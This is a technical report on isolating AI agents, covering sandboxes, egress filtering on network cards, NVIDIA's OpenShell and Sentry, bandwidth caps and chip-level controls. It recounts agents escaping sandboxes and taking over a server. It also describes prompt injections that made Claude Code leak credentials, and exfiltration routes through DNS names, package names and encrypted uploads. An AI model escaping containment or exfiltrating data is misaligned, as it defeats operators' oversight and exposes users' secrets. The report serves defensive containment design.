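Providers sell quite different boundaries under the name "sandbox". InfoQ (2026) compared four of them in June. Microsoft's Azure Container Apps gives each session a microVM on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs use Firecracker and start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started. Google's Agent Sandbox for its Kubernetes service uses gVisor. Cloudflare uses containers across its worldwide network and, for lighter tasks, V8 isolates, which are compartments inside Chrome's JavaScript engine.

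InfoQ considers a microVM a materially stronger boundary than a container for code that nobody has reviewed. This is reasonable, because an agent in a microVM has to get through its own kernel before it reaches anything shared. The safety of the whole service also depends on network access. A gVisor sandbox with no network access is safer for most purposes than a microVM that can contact the entire internet.

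A customer also has to know that the sandbox is on. GitLab, which hosts software projects, runs its coding agents in an open-source sandbox from Anthropic. If the job running the agent lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, the agent runs without it and the network rules no longer apply. The only sign is a warning in the job's log. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab warns that even this setting doesn't fully guarantee the sandbox is used in projects that supply their own software images, because the check only looks for a program with the right name. Agent jobs should fail by default when the sandbox can't be created, because a developer will quickly notice a failure but may never read the log of a job that succeeds.

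### How Anthropic contains its own products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different boundary for each of three products. On claude.ai, the company's chat service, code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's computer. A sandbox built from operating system features lets it read files and write in the project folder, but denies network access by default. Cowork, which does office tasks, originally ran entirely in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, where it could see only the folder the user had chosen and its own settings folder.

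Anthropic chose between these partly based on whether the user could supervise the agent. Programmers can usually judge a command before they approve it, while many office workers can't. But even Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The sandbox cut requests by 84 per cent, because Claude no longer had to ask before taking actions that the sandbox made safe.

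Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp all held, and that the failures came from software it had written around them and from routes it had left open. The company's own account also mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task, so the good record does not cover every sandbox Anthropic has used. The pattern is still plausible, because attackers have been testing the standard components for years, whereas few people outside a company examine the code that connects them.

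Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a malicious project could run commands as soon as somebody opened it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading the settings.

In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt contained routine steps and, hidden among them, an instruction to send the user's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, filters looking for hostile material had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the transfer.

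Cowork's network rules had to permit calls to Anthropic's servers, since the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude an attacker's access key and instructions to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved address. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there. A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts only the key that Cowork issued for the session.

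Strong isolation also meant that companies' security software could no longer monitor what Claude was doing, because from the outside Cowork looked like one opaque virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. It also moved out the tools that users plug in locally, which now run on the user's computer like any other installed program, so the virtual machine no longer limits what they do.

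AWS tries to address the gap these cases expose between limiting what an agent can reach and controlling what it does there. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. The checkpoints share one history of the agent's actions, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer file with any tool, or limit payments to $100 a day. The agent never holds the configured keys, because the network checkpoint inserts them as each request leaves.

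Strands Box is an early version that so far runs only on Macs. If the user gives an agent direct access to a file, the agent's use of that file bypasses the rules and the history. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the checkpoints add a lot of code that users have to trust, and that a bug in it could let an agent get around the policy. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy gives weight to that concern. The checkpoints are best used inside a microVM or another established boundary, so that a bug in a rule does not also expose the host.

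### Why accelerators are harder to share

Cloud companies have divided processors among customers for about two decades. They started dividing GPUs later, and GPUs are still harder to divide. A GPU holds a lot of data in its own memory, which the provider has to clear before another customer uses the GPU. Its computing units share caches and connections, so separating two customers depends on partitioning features inside the chip. It also needs a large driver and the manufacturer's firmware, both of which handle complicated input from the customer's programs. The GPU reads and writes the server's main memory directly, so the IOMMU has to limit which parts of that memory it can reach.

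The simplest method is passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives one virtual machine an entire GPU. Even this adds code that an agent could attack. Firecracker omits passthrough to keep that code small, and Northflank says several sandbox services built on Firecracker therefore cannot run GPU work. Northflank sells a competing product, but the missing feature in Nitro Sandboxes is consistent with its explanation. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) introduced the company's first machines with partitioned GPUs. The smallest share is one-eighth of a GPU with 3 GB of memory, and the uses AWS suggests are mostly graphics work.

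Most agents can avoid the problem because their commands can run in a microVM without a GPU, away from the model. An agent that has to use a GPU itself, for example to train a small model, should have a whole one in a full virtual machine or on a dedicated server.

### Isolation for each arrangement

In the one-cloud arrangement, the agent should get a new microVM for each task, on a host that the provider maintains and patches. The agent runs code that no person has read, so it should not share a kernel with anything valuable. The model runs elsewhere at the same provider, so the microVM needs no GPU. gVisor is acceptable for short tasks if the agent has no valuable credentials and its network access is narrow. Agents that test cyber-attacks need dedicated servers with a separate network and cloud account, because they may foreseeably try to break out during such tests.

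The two-cloud arrangement calls for the same microVM, with the harness and the key to the model outside it. A thief could use a stolen key from any machine, and the provider of the agent's machine could not stop that. The connection to the model's host needs particular care because it carries encrypted traffic to an address that the rules have to allow. Files could leave Cowork by this route. A proxy should accept only the deployer's own key and only the functions the agent needs. It should run outside the agent's microVM so that an agent with administrator rights in the microVM cannot change it.

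A self-run model usually occupies one or more dedicated servers with GPUs. The customer should run the agent's commands in microVMs on a different server. If the model and the microVMs share a machine, an agent that escapes its microVM can reach the model's weights and switch off the customer's monitoring tools. Bare-metal servers give the customer full use of the processor's virtualisation features, so Firecracker and Kata Containers both work there. The customer also has to patch the host, which would otherwise be the provider's job, and the October flaw made that patching urgent.

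Vendors are starting to offer this separation as a product. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product that runs each agent in its own microVM on the customer's ordinary servers, with the supervising software and the real credentials kept outside the microVM. Customers can still choose ordinary containers for agents they consider low-risk. The product is in early preview, and the description comes from the vendor.

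The cloud provider has no say in that choice and may not know what the customer chose. The provider itself can enforce only the boundary around the whole server.

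## Watching and blocking an agent's traffic from separate hardware

Egress control means setting rules for which outside addresses and services a workload may contact. A provider can enforce these rules on the server's DPU, the separate processor on its network card. But the provider rarely knows what a particular agent needs to contact, so the deployer has to supply most of the rules.

### Denying connections by default

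Under a deny-by-default policy, the list of permitted destinations starts empty, and a workload can contact only the destinations somebody has added. A list of forbidden addresses works badly against an agent looking for a way out, because the agent needs only one address that nobody thought to forbid.

The simplest rule consists of an address and a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine. Data travels in packets, each with its destination at the front. A filter compares that destination with the list of allowed ones and drops the packet if nothing matches, without needing to read the contents.

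Large websites share addresses and change them often, so many filters match a site's name instead. This opens another way to leak data. To find a site's address, a machine queries a name server, which may forward the query to a server run by the name's owner. An agent could put a password into a made-up name under an attacker's domain and look up that name. The password would reach the attacker without the agent connecting to the attacker's site. The sandbox should therefore get answers only for names on the allowlist.

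Anthropic learned from Cowork that approving an address also approves every function available there. A policy can instead control individual requests. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read from an approved service but not write to it. To enforce such a policy, a filter has to read the request, which encryption normally hides.

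### A policy for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has the same task as Codex in the earlier example, adding an architecture diagram to a README file. The project is public, and the agent needs a drawing tool from the deployer's package server. It uploads its work to a branch, a separate copy of the project where changes wait for review. A short policy might look like this:

| Destination | What the agent may do | Credential |
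|---|---|---|
| The model's host | Send prompts and receive replies | The deployer's key, which a proxy adds outside the sandbox |
| The code host, this project only | Read files; upload to the branch "readme-diagram" | A key for this project that expires after two hours |
| The internal package server | Download approved packages | None |
| Any other address | Nothing | None |

The agent requests the drawing tool from the package server. The request goes through because the server is on the list and the package is approved.

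Next, the agent tries to leave a message for another agent by uploading a text file to the package server. The policy allows only downloads from that server, so the proxy blocks the request. A filter that checked only the address would have let it through.

The agent then reads a project file in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It follows them and copies a database password from a settings file into the README on its branch. The project is public, so anyone can now read the password. The policy allowed the upload because the agent used a valid key and the right branch. A scanner might recognise a password in plain text, but the agent could hide it in the diagram instead. Keeping the password out of the sandbox would have prevented the leak, as would using a private branch that a person reviews before anything becomes public.

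Even a download request can carry data out, because it contains the name of a package. If the package server looks up unknown packages on the internet, the agent can leak the password by requesting a package whose name includes it. The policy therefore limits downloads to packages that someone has already approved.

### Why the filter belongs on another processor

NVIDIA argues for moving the filter to a DPU because an attacker who has taken over a server can disable the security software on it. NVIDIA sells DPUs, but the argument is sound. When OpenAI's agents took over a server in July, they also obtained the credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

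A DPU combines a general-purpose processor with a fast network interface and circuits for specialised work. NVIDIA rates its BlueField-4 at 800 gigabits per second and the older BlueField-3 at 400. Software cannot examine every packet at such speeds, so in a typical design the card's processor checks only the first packet of each connection against the policy and stores the result in a table. Circuits on the card then look up later packets in that table. Reading whole requests takes much more work, so an operator may want to do it only for connections where the policy depends on content.

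The separation fails if software on the server can reconfigure the DPU, so the provider has to prevent that. Every route out of the server also has to pass through the DPU or an equivalent filter. The systems integrator WWT describes a unit of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which trains and runs large models, as containing one BlueField-4 DPU and four other network cards. NVIDIA's security software gets some information about traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network between AI servers, by reading parts of the operating system's memory. This suggests that the traffic does not cross the DPU. If so, an agent that controlled one of these servers might reach neighbouring servers without passing through the DPU's filter.

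### OpenShell, the software boundary

On 28 September, NVIDIA (2026) launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines a software boundary called OpenShell with a hardware boundary called Sentry. NVIDIA developed the platform partly in response to reports of agents breaking out of test environments. In October, NVIDIA presented an extended version, the OpenShell Reference Architecture.

OpenShell is open-source software that runs on the server's main processor. NVIDIA (2026) lists four parts:

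- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The sandbox limits the agent's access to files and processes.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, checks outbound requests against the policy and controls access to credentials.
- The policy prover uses formal verification to check that a policy grants no more than a ceiling set by the organisation.

The agent's only network path goes through the supervisor, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. An agent that needs to reach another destination can ask the supervisor for access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service Slack so that people can approve or reject such requests there.

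NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) explains that each sandbox has its own deny-by-default policy, so agents on the same server cannot contact each other. OpenShell also removes an agent's credentials when it deletes the sandbox. Both measures would have hindered OpenAI's agents, which shared a credential and left keys behind for one another. But the sandbox NVIDIA describes is a container, a weaker boundary than a microVM.

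The harness starts inside the sandbox, along with its plug-ins and tools. NVIDIA argues that a control is ineffective if an agent can decline to use it. This sandbox covers the tools that users plug into Codex, which Codex's own sandbox does not. If an agent starts other agents, each gets a sandbox with limits it cannot exceed.

NVIDIA tested some of this in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository, Biometric Update reports. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents never wrote to the repository. The result supports putting a fixed rule behind an AI reviewer, since a company with many agents would otherwise see such mistakes regularly. But NVIDIA was testing its own product,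 and the trial lasted only nine hours in total, whereas OpenAI's agents had weeks.

### One request through Sentry

OpenShell runs on the same server as the agent, so an agent that takes over the server could defeat it. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 card and is meant to keep working if that happens. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry's components, which would handle the coding agent's upload to the code host as follows.

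The supervisor approves the upload, and the data arrives at the card. A proxy called DOCA Tower, based on the open-source program Envoy, intercepts the connection and decrypts it. Normally only the agent's machine and the code host could decrypt it, and the code host would prove its identity with a certificate. The operator generally has to install its own certificate authority in the sandbox so that programs there accept a proxy of this kind in place of the real site. The proxy reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the code host.

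Programs that insist on the real site's certificate stop working behind such a proxy. An agent can also encrypt a file before uploading it, so that the proxy can read the request but not the file. The proxy could reject files it cannot read, but that would also block some legitimate uploads.

DOCA Tower then checks the request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating policies. The rules can cover the request's destination and type, as well as what is running on the server. A rule can require the container's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, to match that of the approved version, or require every program to be on an approved list. The coding agent's upload would pass if it went to the right branch from an unaltered container.

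DOCA Argus provides information about the container by inspecting the memory of the agent's environment from the card. If the agent has started an unapproved program and disabled the server's security software, Argus may still find the program. But Argus has to interpret records kept by the server's operating system, and an agent in control of that system could presumably falsify some of them. Memory inspection would not work if the agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

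Sentry can also use AI models to look for signs that an agent has strayed from its task. The operator can hold each request until the check finishes, which slows the agent down, or let the request continue while the models check a copy. The second option is faster, but the agent could publish a password before the check finishes.

Finally, Sentry lets the request through, blocks it or quarantines the agent. It keeps a record, designed to reveal tampering, on the card and can send signed activity data to the operator's other security systems. Investigators could use this record even if the agent had erased the server's logs. However, the record might show the README containing the password only as a permitted upload, unless one of the AI models had recognised the problem.

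### Evidence for NVIDIA's claims

NVIDIA claims in its October press release, reproduced by Investing News, that Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds" if an agent tries to leave its software boundary. HotHardware noted at the launch that the company had given few details of what this means, and no test method for the figure appears to be public. A card can plausibly cut a connection in milliseconds once a rule has matched, but recognising that an agent is misusing a permitted connection could take much longer. Even with a 10-millisecond response, an agent could send 125 megabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection before being stopped.

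No independent evaluation of Sentry appears to be public. *Neue Hardware-Sicherheit soll KI-Agenten kontrollieren*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, treats it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. It also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware the agent runs on and the hardware that watches it. A flaw common to both could weaken the separation. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that the security firm Wiz found a critical container escape in NVIDIA's software in 2025.

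OpenShell 0.1.0 is free to use. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a price for Sentry or a date when cloud customers can rent it. The company described the whole reference architecture as available in October, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). But a reference architecture is a design for others to build, and Sentry needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*). NVIDIA has since announced smaller servers with BlueField-4 cards that Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell. Some of the technology is older, since NVIDIA's deployment guide already describes Argus as a service on BlueField-3.

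NVIDIA has a commercial reason to present containment as a hardware problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours better engineering over broad regulation, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that restrictions on AI would probably reduce the company's sales. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia’s scale-in play*, expects the new role for DPUs to strengthen NVIDIA's position in the industry. This doesn't make the design wrong, but it is a reason for cloud providers to run their own tests of Sentry before relying on it.

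Tom's Hardware also objects that the platform does little about people who deliberately misuse AI. Sentry enforces the operator's policy, and an operator who wants an agent to attack others will write a policy that permits it. A cloud provider could partly address this by setting limits that customers' policies cannot exceed, much as OpenShell's policy prover does within one organisation.

### What a bandwidth cap does

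A cap on outbound traffic works even when the provider cannot read the content. It is most useful against the theft of a model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing those bits by the connection speed gives the shortest time needed to send the file out.

| Outbound limit | 1 TB of model weights | 1 MB of passwords and documents |
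|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s (a BlueField-4's full speed) | 10 seconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 0.08 milliseconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 milliseconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | About 9 days | 0.8 seconds |

Staff cannot investigate an alert and respond in 80 seconds, but they have a good chance of doing so in nine days. The cap has little effect on a server that only answers prompts, because text takes up little bandwidth. Tokens, the fragments of words that models process, take about four bytes each, so 10 Mbit/s can carry roughly 300,000 of them per second, before any overhead. Backups and copies of the model need more bandwidth, so they should use a separate route that someone opens for the purpose.

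The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that could send parts of the same file. An agent that spread the weights over 100 servers, each capped at 10 Mbit/s, could send them out in a little over two hours. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that time. A limit on total volume helps with slow leaks. At 1 gigabyte a day, the full terabyte would take 1,000 days.

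A cap would have done little in the 2026 incidents, which mostly involved small amounts of data, such as credentials.

### Whether the card is on the only path to the model

In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD, a large installation for running models and agents, the agent and the model run on separate sets of processors. A BlueField-4 card sits on the agent machine's only path to the model. Cutting that path prevents the agent from choosing its next action, because each step needs a new reply from the model. But a program the agent has already started can keep running, so the card also has to cut the machine's other connections.

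Using the same cloud company for the agent and the model provides this property only if the company builds the arrangement that way. Help Net Security reports that the architecture can run on cloud operating systems from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. But Sentry needs a BlueField-4, and the AWS servers described earlier send their traffic through Amazon's own Nitro cards. On those servers a customer could presumably use OpenShell, but AWS would have to build its own version of Sentry. If the agent is also permitted to reach a website with a chatbot, it has a second path to a model.

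In the two-cloud arrangement, the first provider's card can read calls to the model's host only if the customer has set up the sandbox to accept a decrypting proxy. The model's host has the prompts, but it cannot inspect the memory of the agent's machine or see its other traffic. If the rules also allow a second model host, neither company can stop the agent by cutting off only the original host. Some developers may bring the two sides together. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, for example, is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents.

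A customer may run its own model on the same server as the agent. Calls between the two then never reach the network card, so the provider cannot interrupt them without stopping the server. If the model and agent run on separate servers, the customer can route the calls through a DPU, but this would not work if another link bypassed the DPU. In either case, the provider can still restrict which destinations the agent can reach and cap its bandwidth. Those limits would protect outsiders, even though the agent could continue to plan and run programs inside the server.

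### The privacy cost of reading traffic

A decrypting proxy can read everything the agent sends through it. For a coding agent, this includes source code and passwords. For an agent that answers customers' emails, it includes messages from people who never agreed to the inspection and may not know an agent is involved. Inspecting the agent's memory can expose more, because memory may hold data the agent never sends.

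It matters a great deal whether the customer or the cloud provider runs the proxy. Many companies already decrypt their own employees' traffic, but if the cloud provider does it, an outside company gains access to material that the customer may have chosen that provider to protect. AWS tells customers that it has no mechanism for reading their memory, and it could not say the same about a server where it ran a tool like Argus.

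The proxy also creates a new target for attackers. Anyone who breaks into it can read traffic from every agent that uses it, and anyone who steals the private key behind its certificates can impersonate other websites to those agents. The number of agents can be large. NVIDIA cites a measurement by the cloud company CoreWeave in which one rack could run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. Records that include the content of requests add to the risk, so for most purposes records should hold only the time, agent, destination, type of request and decision.

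A provider can avoid much of this cost by dividing the work with the customer. The customer runs the proxy on a machine the agent cannot reach, decrypts the traffic there and decides which requests to allow. The provider's card blocks all connections from the agent's machine except those to the proxy and limits which destinations the proxy can contact, without decrypting anything. An agent that took over its own machine would still have to go through the proxy. If it took over the proxy as well, it could still reach only the destinations the provider allows.

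This arrangement should be the default for customers' agents. Provider-run decryption is easier to justify for tests of dangerous abilities, because the customer can agree to it in advance and keep unrelated personal data off the machines.

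## Controls built into AI chips

A filter on the network card limits what an agent can reach. Other proposals would put controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, in the accelerators that train and run models. Researchers designed most of these mechanisms to enforce export controls or verify treaties, and few would help much against an agent that is already running.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips interest regulators because they are physical objects and a few companies dominate their supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

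| Control | What it would do | Main purpose | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | Record how much computation a chip has done, in a form the owner cannot alter | Checking reports about large training runs | Proposal |
| Link limits | Cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed | Preventing unapproved training runs | Proposal |
| Location verification | Show roughly where a chip is | Export control | Product |
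| Expiring licence | Stop a chip unless an authority renews its permission | Control of training; export control | Published design |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) | Apply programmable rules to all data entering or leaving a chip | Treaty verification | Published design; work on a prototype began by 2024 |

Metering and link limits both deal with training. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach that number in about 116 days. A regulator could use signed meter readings to check the developer's figure if it also knew which chips had trained the model.

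Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data over fast links. If the chips encrypted those links and connected only to approved partners, a regulator could cap how many chips are linked together. O'Gara and colleagues want such a cap to leave smaller training runs and inference unaffected, so it would not restrict most deployed agents.

### A licence from issue to expiry

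Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip's firmware disables it unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip can check a licence without a connection to the regulator, so the owner could deliver the licence as a file. A cycle might work like this:

1. The chip produces a request containing its identity and a new random number, and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer stored inside. The regulator already has the matching public key.
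2. The regulator checks the chip against its register of owners and permitted uses. If it approves, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and sets an allowance, either a period or an amount of computation.
3. The owner loads the licence. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip and that nobody has used it before, and adds the allowance to a counter.
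4. The counter runs down. It sits in memory that keeps its contents without power, so restarting the chip does not refill it.
5. The chip requests a new licence before the old one runs out. If none arrives, the counter reaches zero and the chip stops accepting work.

Petrie's design needs three security features that he considers relatively common. Firmware verification prevents the owner from installing firmware without the licence check. Rollback protection prevents a return to older official firmware, and secure memory protects the counter. He estimated in 2024 that existing chips with these features could support a minimal version of the design within a year.

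If the regulator issues a 30-day licence on 1 March and learns on 3 March that the chip is running a dangerous agent, the regulator can refuse the next licence, but the chip will keep working until 31 March. The delay is longest when the regulator decides to refuse just after a renewal, because the whole licence remains. If owners may renew early, the unused part of the old licence adds to that time.

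| Licence length | How early owners may renew | Longest a chip can run after the regulator decides to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7 days | 97 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 37 days |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

OpenAI had about four hours between the alert of 19 July and the agents' takeover of a server. Only the one-hour licence would be certain to expire in that time, and only if the regulator acted within 2 hours and 50 minutes of the alert.

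Short licences make every chip depend on the signing service. With one-hour licences, a failure of that service would stop the first chips after 10 minutes and the last after 70. A fleet of 100,000 chips would also need 2.4 million licences a day, so software would have to approve nearly all of them without human review.

Limiting the number of operations a chip can perform is even less suitable for stopping an agent. A limit that allows 30 days of use at full speed would allow 300 days at a tenth of the chip's capacity, and a model that serves only one agent may well leave its chips idle most of the time. A time limit avoids this problem, but the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down or reset.

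### FlexHEG

A licence can only allow or stop a chip's work. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a more general device, mainly for agreements between governments that do not trust each other. A small secure processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going into or out of the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. The processor would be programmable, so governments could agree on new rules without replacing the chips.

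*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of guarantee. An owner could prove that its chips have always followed certain rules, without revealing anything else about their use. The device could also refuse to run work that breaks a rule. Owners could commit themselves to a rule that they cannot remove for a set period. Finally, the device could require an authority's approval before running some or all work, as a licensing scheme does.

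Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could block the accelerator unless the owner regularly installs firmware updates, for example every three months. In an emergency, this has the same weakness as a three-month licence. The interval is adjustable, but shortening it would require an update, which owners might not install until the current interval ends.

In 2024, researchers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements, and they expected full development to take several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to two years to develop a device that sits next to an existing chip and confirms its location, plus a year for mass production and fitting. No chip maker appears to sell an accelerator with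 a FlexHEG, or one that stops working without a regulator's licence.

### Location verification as a product

Location verification is further along because there is demand for it in export enforcement. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers move them there through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity.

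Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply after a round trip of 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, could not reply in under 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without giving the chip's private key to another machine. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location, usually enough to identify the country but not the building. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

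Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips. NVIDIA itself now sells chips that work with Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that was optional when it was introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

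A program on the server collects readings such as temperature and utilisation, according to NVIDIA's technical introduction. The GPU signs evidence about its firmware and settings with a built-in certificate, and an NVIDIA service compares the evidence with the expected values once a day or on request. This check, a form of attestation, works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100. Fleet Intelligence can still monitor Hopper chips in other ways.

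It is less clear how the service establishes location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, lists network delay among the data the service uses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not specified how it will verify location during audits. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed a start date for the requirement or any penalties for refusing.

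Fleet Intelligence can't stop anything, because its program on the server only reads data. *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (Mujtaba, December 2025) reports that NVIDIA denied including a kill switch. An AI agent with administrator rights on the server could presumably turn the program off, but it could not forge the GPU's signature, so the provider would at least notice that the reports had stopped.

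### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of chip monitoring in the US. As of 4 December 2026, it was not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

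The requirement has become weaker since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. An early text from the House Select Committee on China would have required companies to equip advanced chips with location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. A later draft at the House Rules Committee changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which seems to leave more room for methods outside the chip. By the end of August 2025, another text at the Rules Committee had extended the deadline to a year.

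The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version does not require companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off. It accepts existing security practices, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

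Eastland describes the measure in the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection, although the company has not shown publicly how well the service detects smuggling.

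The Act would help the authorities locate exported chips. It would not cover chips that stay in American data centres, and a chip's location does not show who is renting it or what an agent is doing with it.

### Stopping one agent among many

The coding agent from the earlier example uses a model that runs elsewhere, on accelerators that may process requests from many customers together. These chips multiply large tables of numbers and move the results through memory. The arithmetic looks much the same whether the model is writing a command to save a file or to delete a database, and nothing in it identifies the customer or the purpose of the task.

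If a regulator stopped one of these chips, every customer using it would lose service until the host moved their requests to other chips. The agent's requests would move too. To stop the agent through licences, the regulator would have to stop all of the host's chips that could run the model, whereas the host only has to refuse requests that use the agent's key.

A FlexHEG's secure processor would have access to prompts and replies, so in principle it could check them for signs of harm. But it would have to interpret them from numbers whose format varies between models. The host's own software can check the same material as ordinary text, with the customer's account attached.

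Chip controls suit the self-run arrangement better, because stopping the server's chips stops the customer's model and probably affects nobody else. But the cloud provider can already reset that server or cut off its network. A licence helps when the provider cannot or will not act, for instance when a smuggled chip runs an agent in a data centre whose operator ignores complaints. The regulator would still have to identify the chips involved.

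Limits on how many chips can be linked together could restrict where a large model can run. A model that takes up 1 terabyte needs at least five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, so a limit of four linked chips would prevent anyone, including legitimate users, from running it normally.

One FlexHEG function would help with containment more directly. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting a model's weights so that only specified FlexHEG devices can use them. If an agent copied the weights out despite a bandwidth cap, ordinary chips could not run them. This would protect a developer's private models but not open-weight models, which are already public.

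### Tampering by the owner

When chip controls enforce export rules or treaties, the attacker may be the chip's owner, possibly a government with a well-equipped laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". If an attacker extracts a chip's private key, another device can impersonate the chip and report a false location. Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

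If someone tried to open the FlexHEG enclosure, it would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. A false alarm would therefore destroy an expensive chip.

An AI agent normally has no physical access to the chip, so containment depends more on secure firmware than on resistance to drilling or probing. Fairly modest protection might be enough in the data centre of a provider that wants the control to work, but such a provider also has the least need for the control. A chip licence would add the most when an uncooperative owner has physical access to the chip, which is also when the protection is least reliable.

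### Who holds the power to refuse

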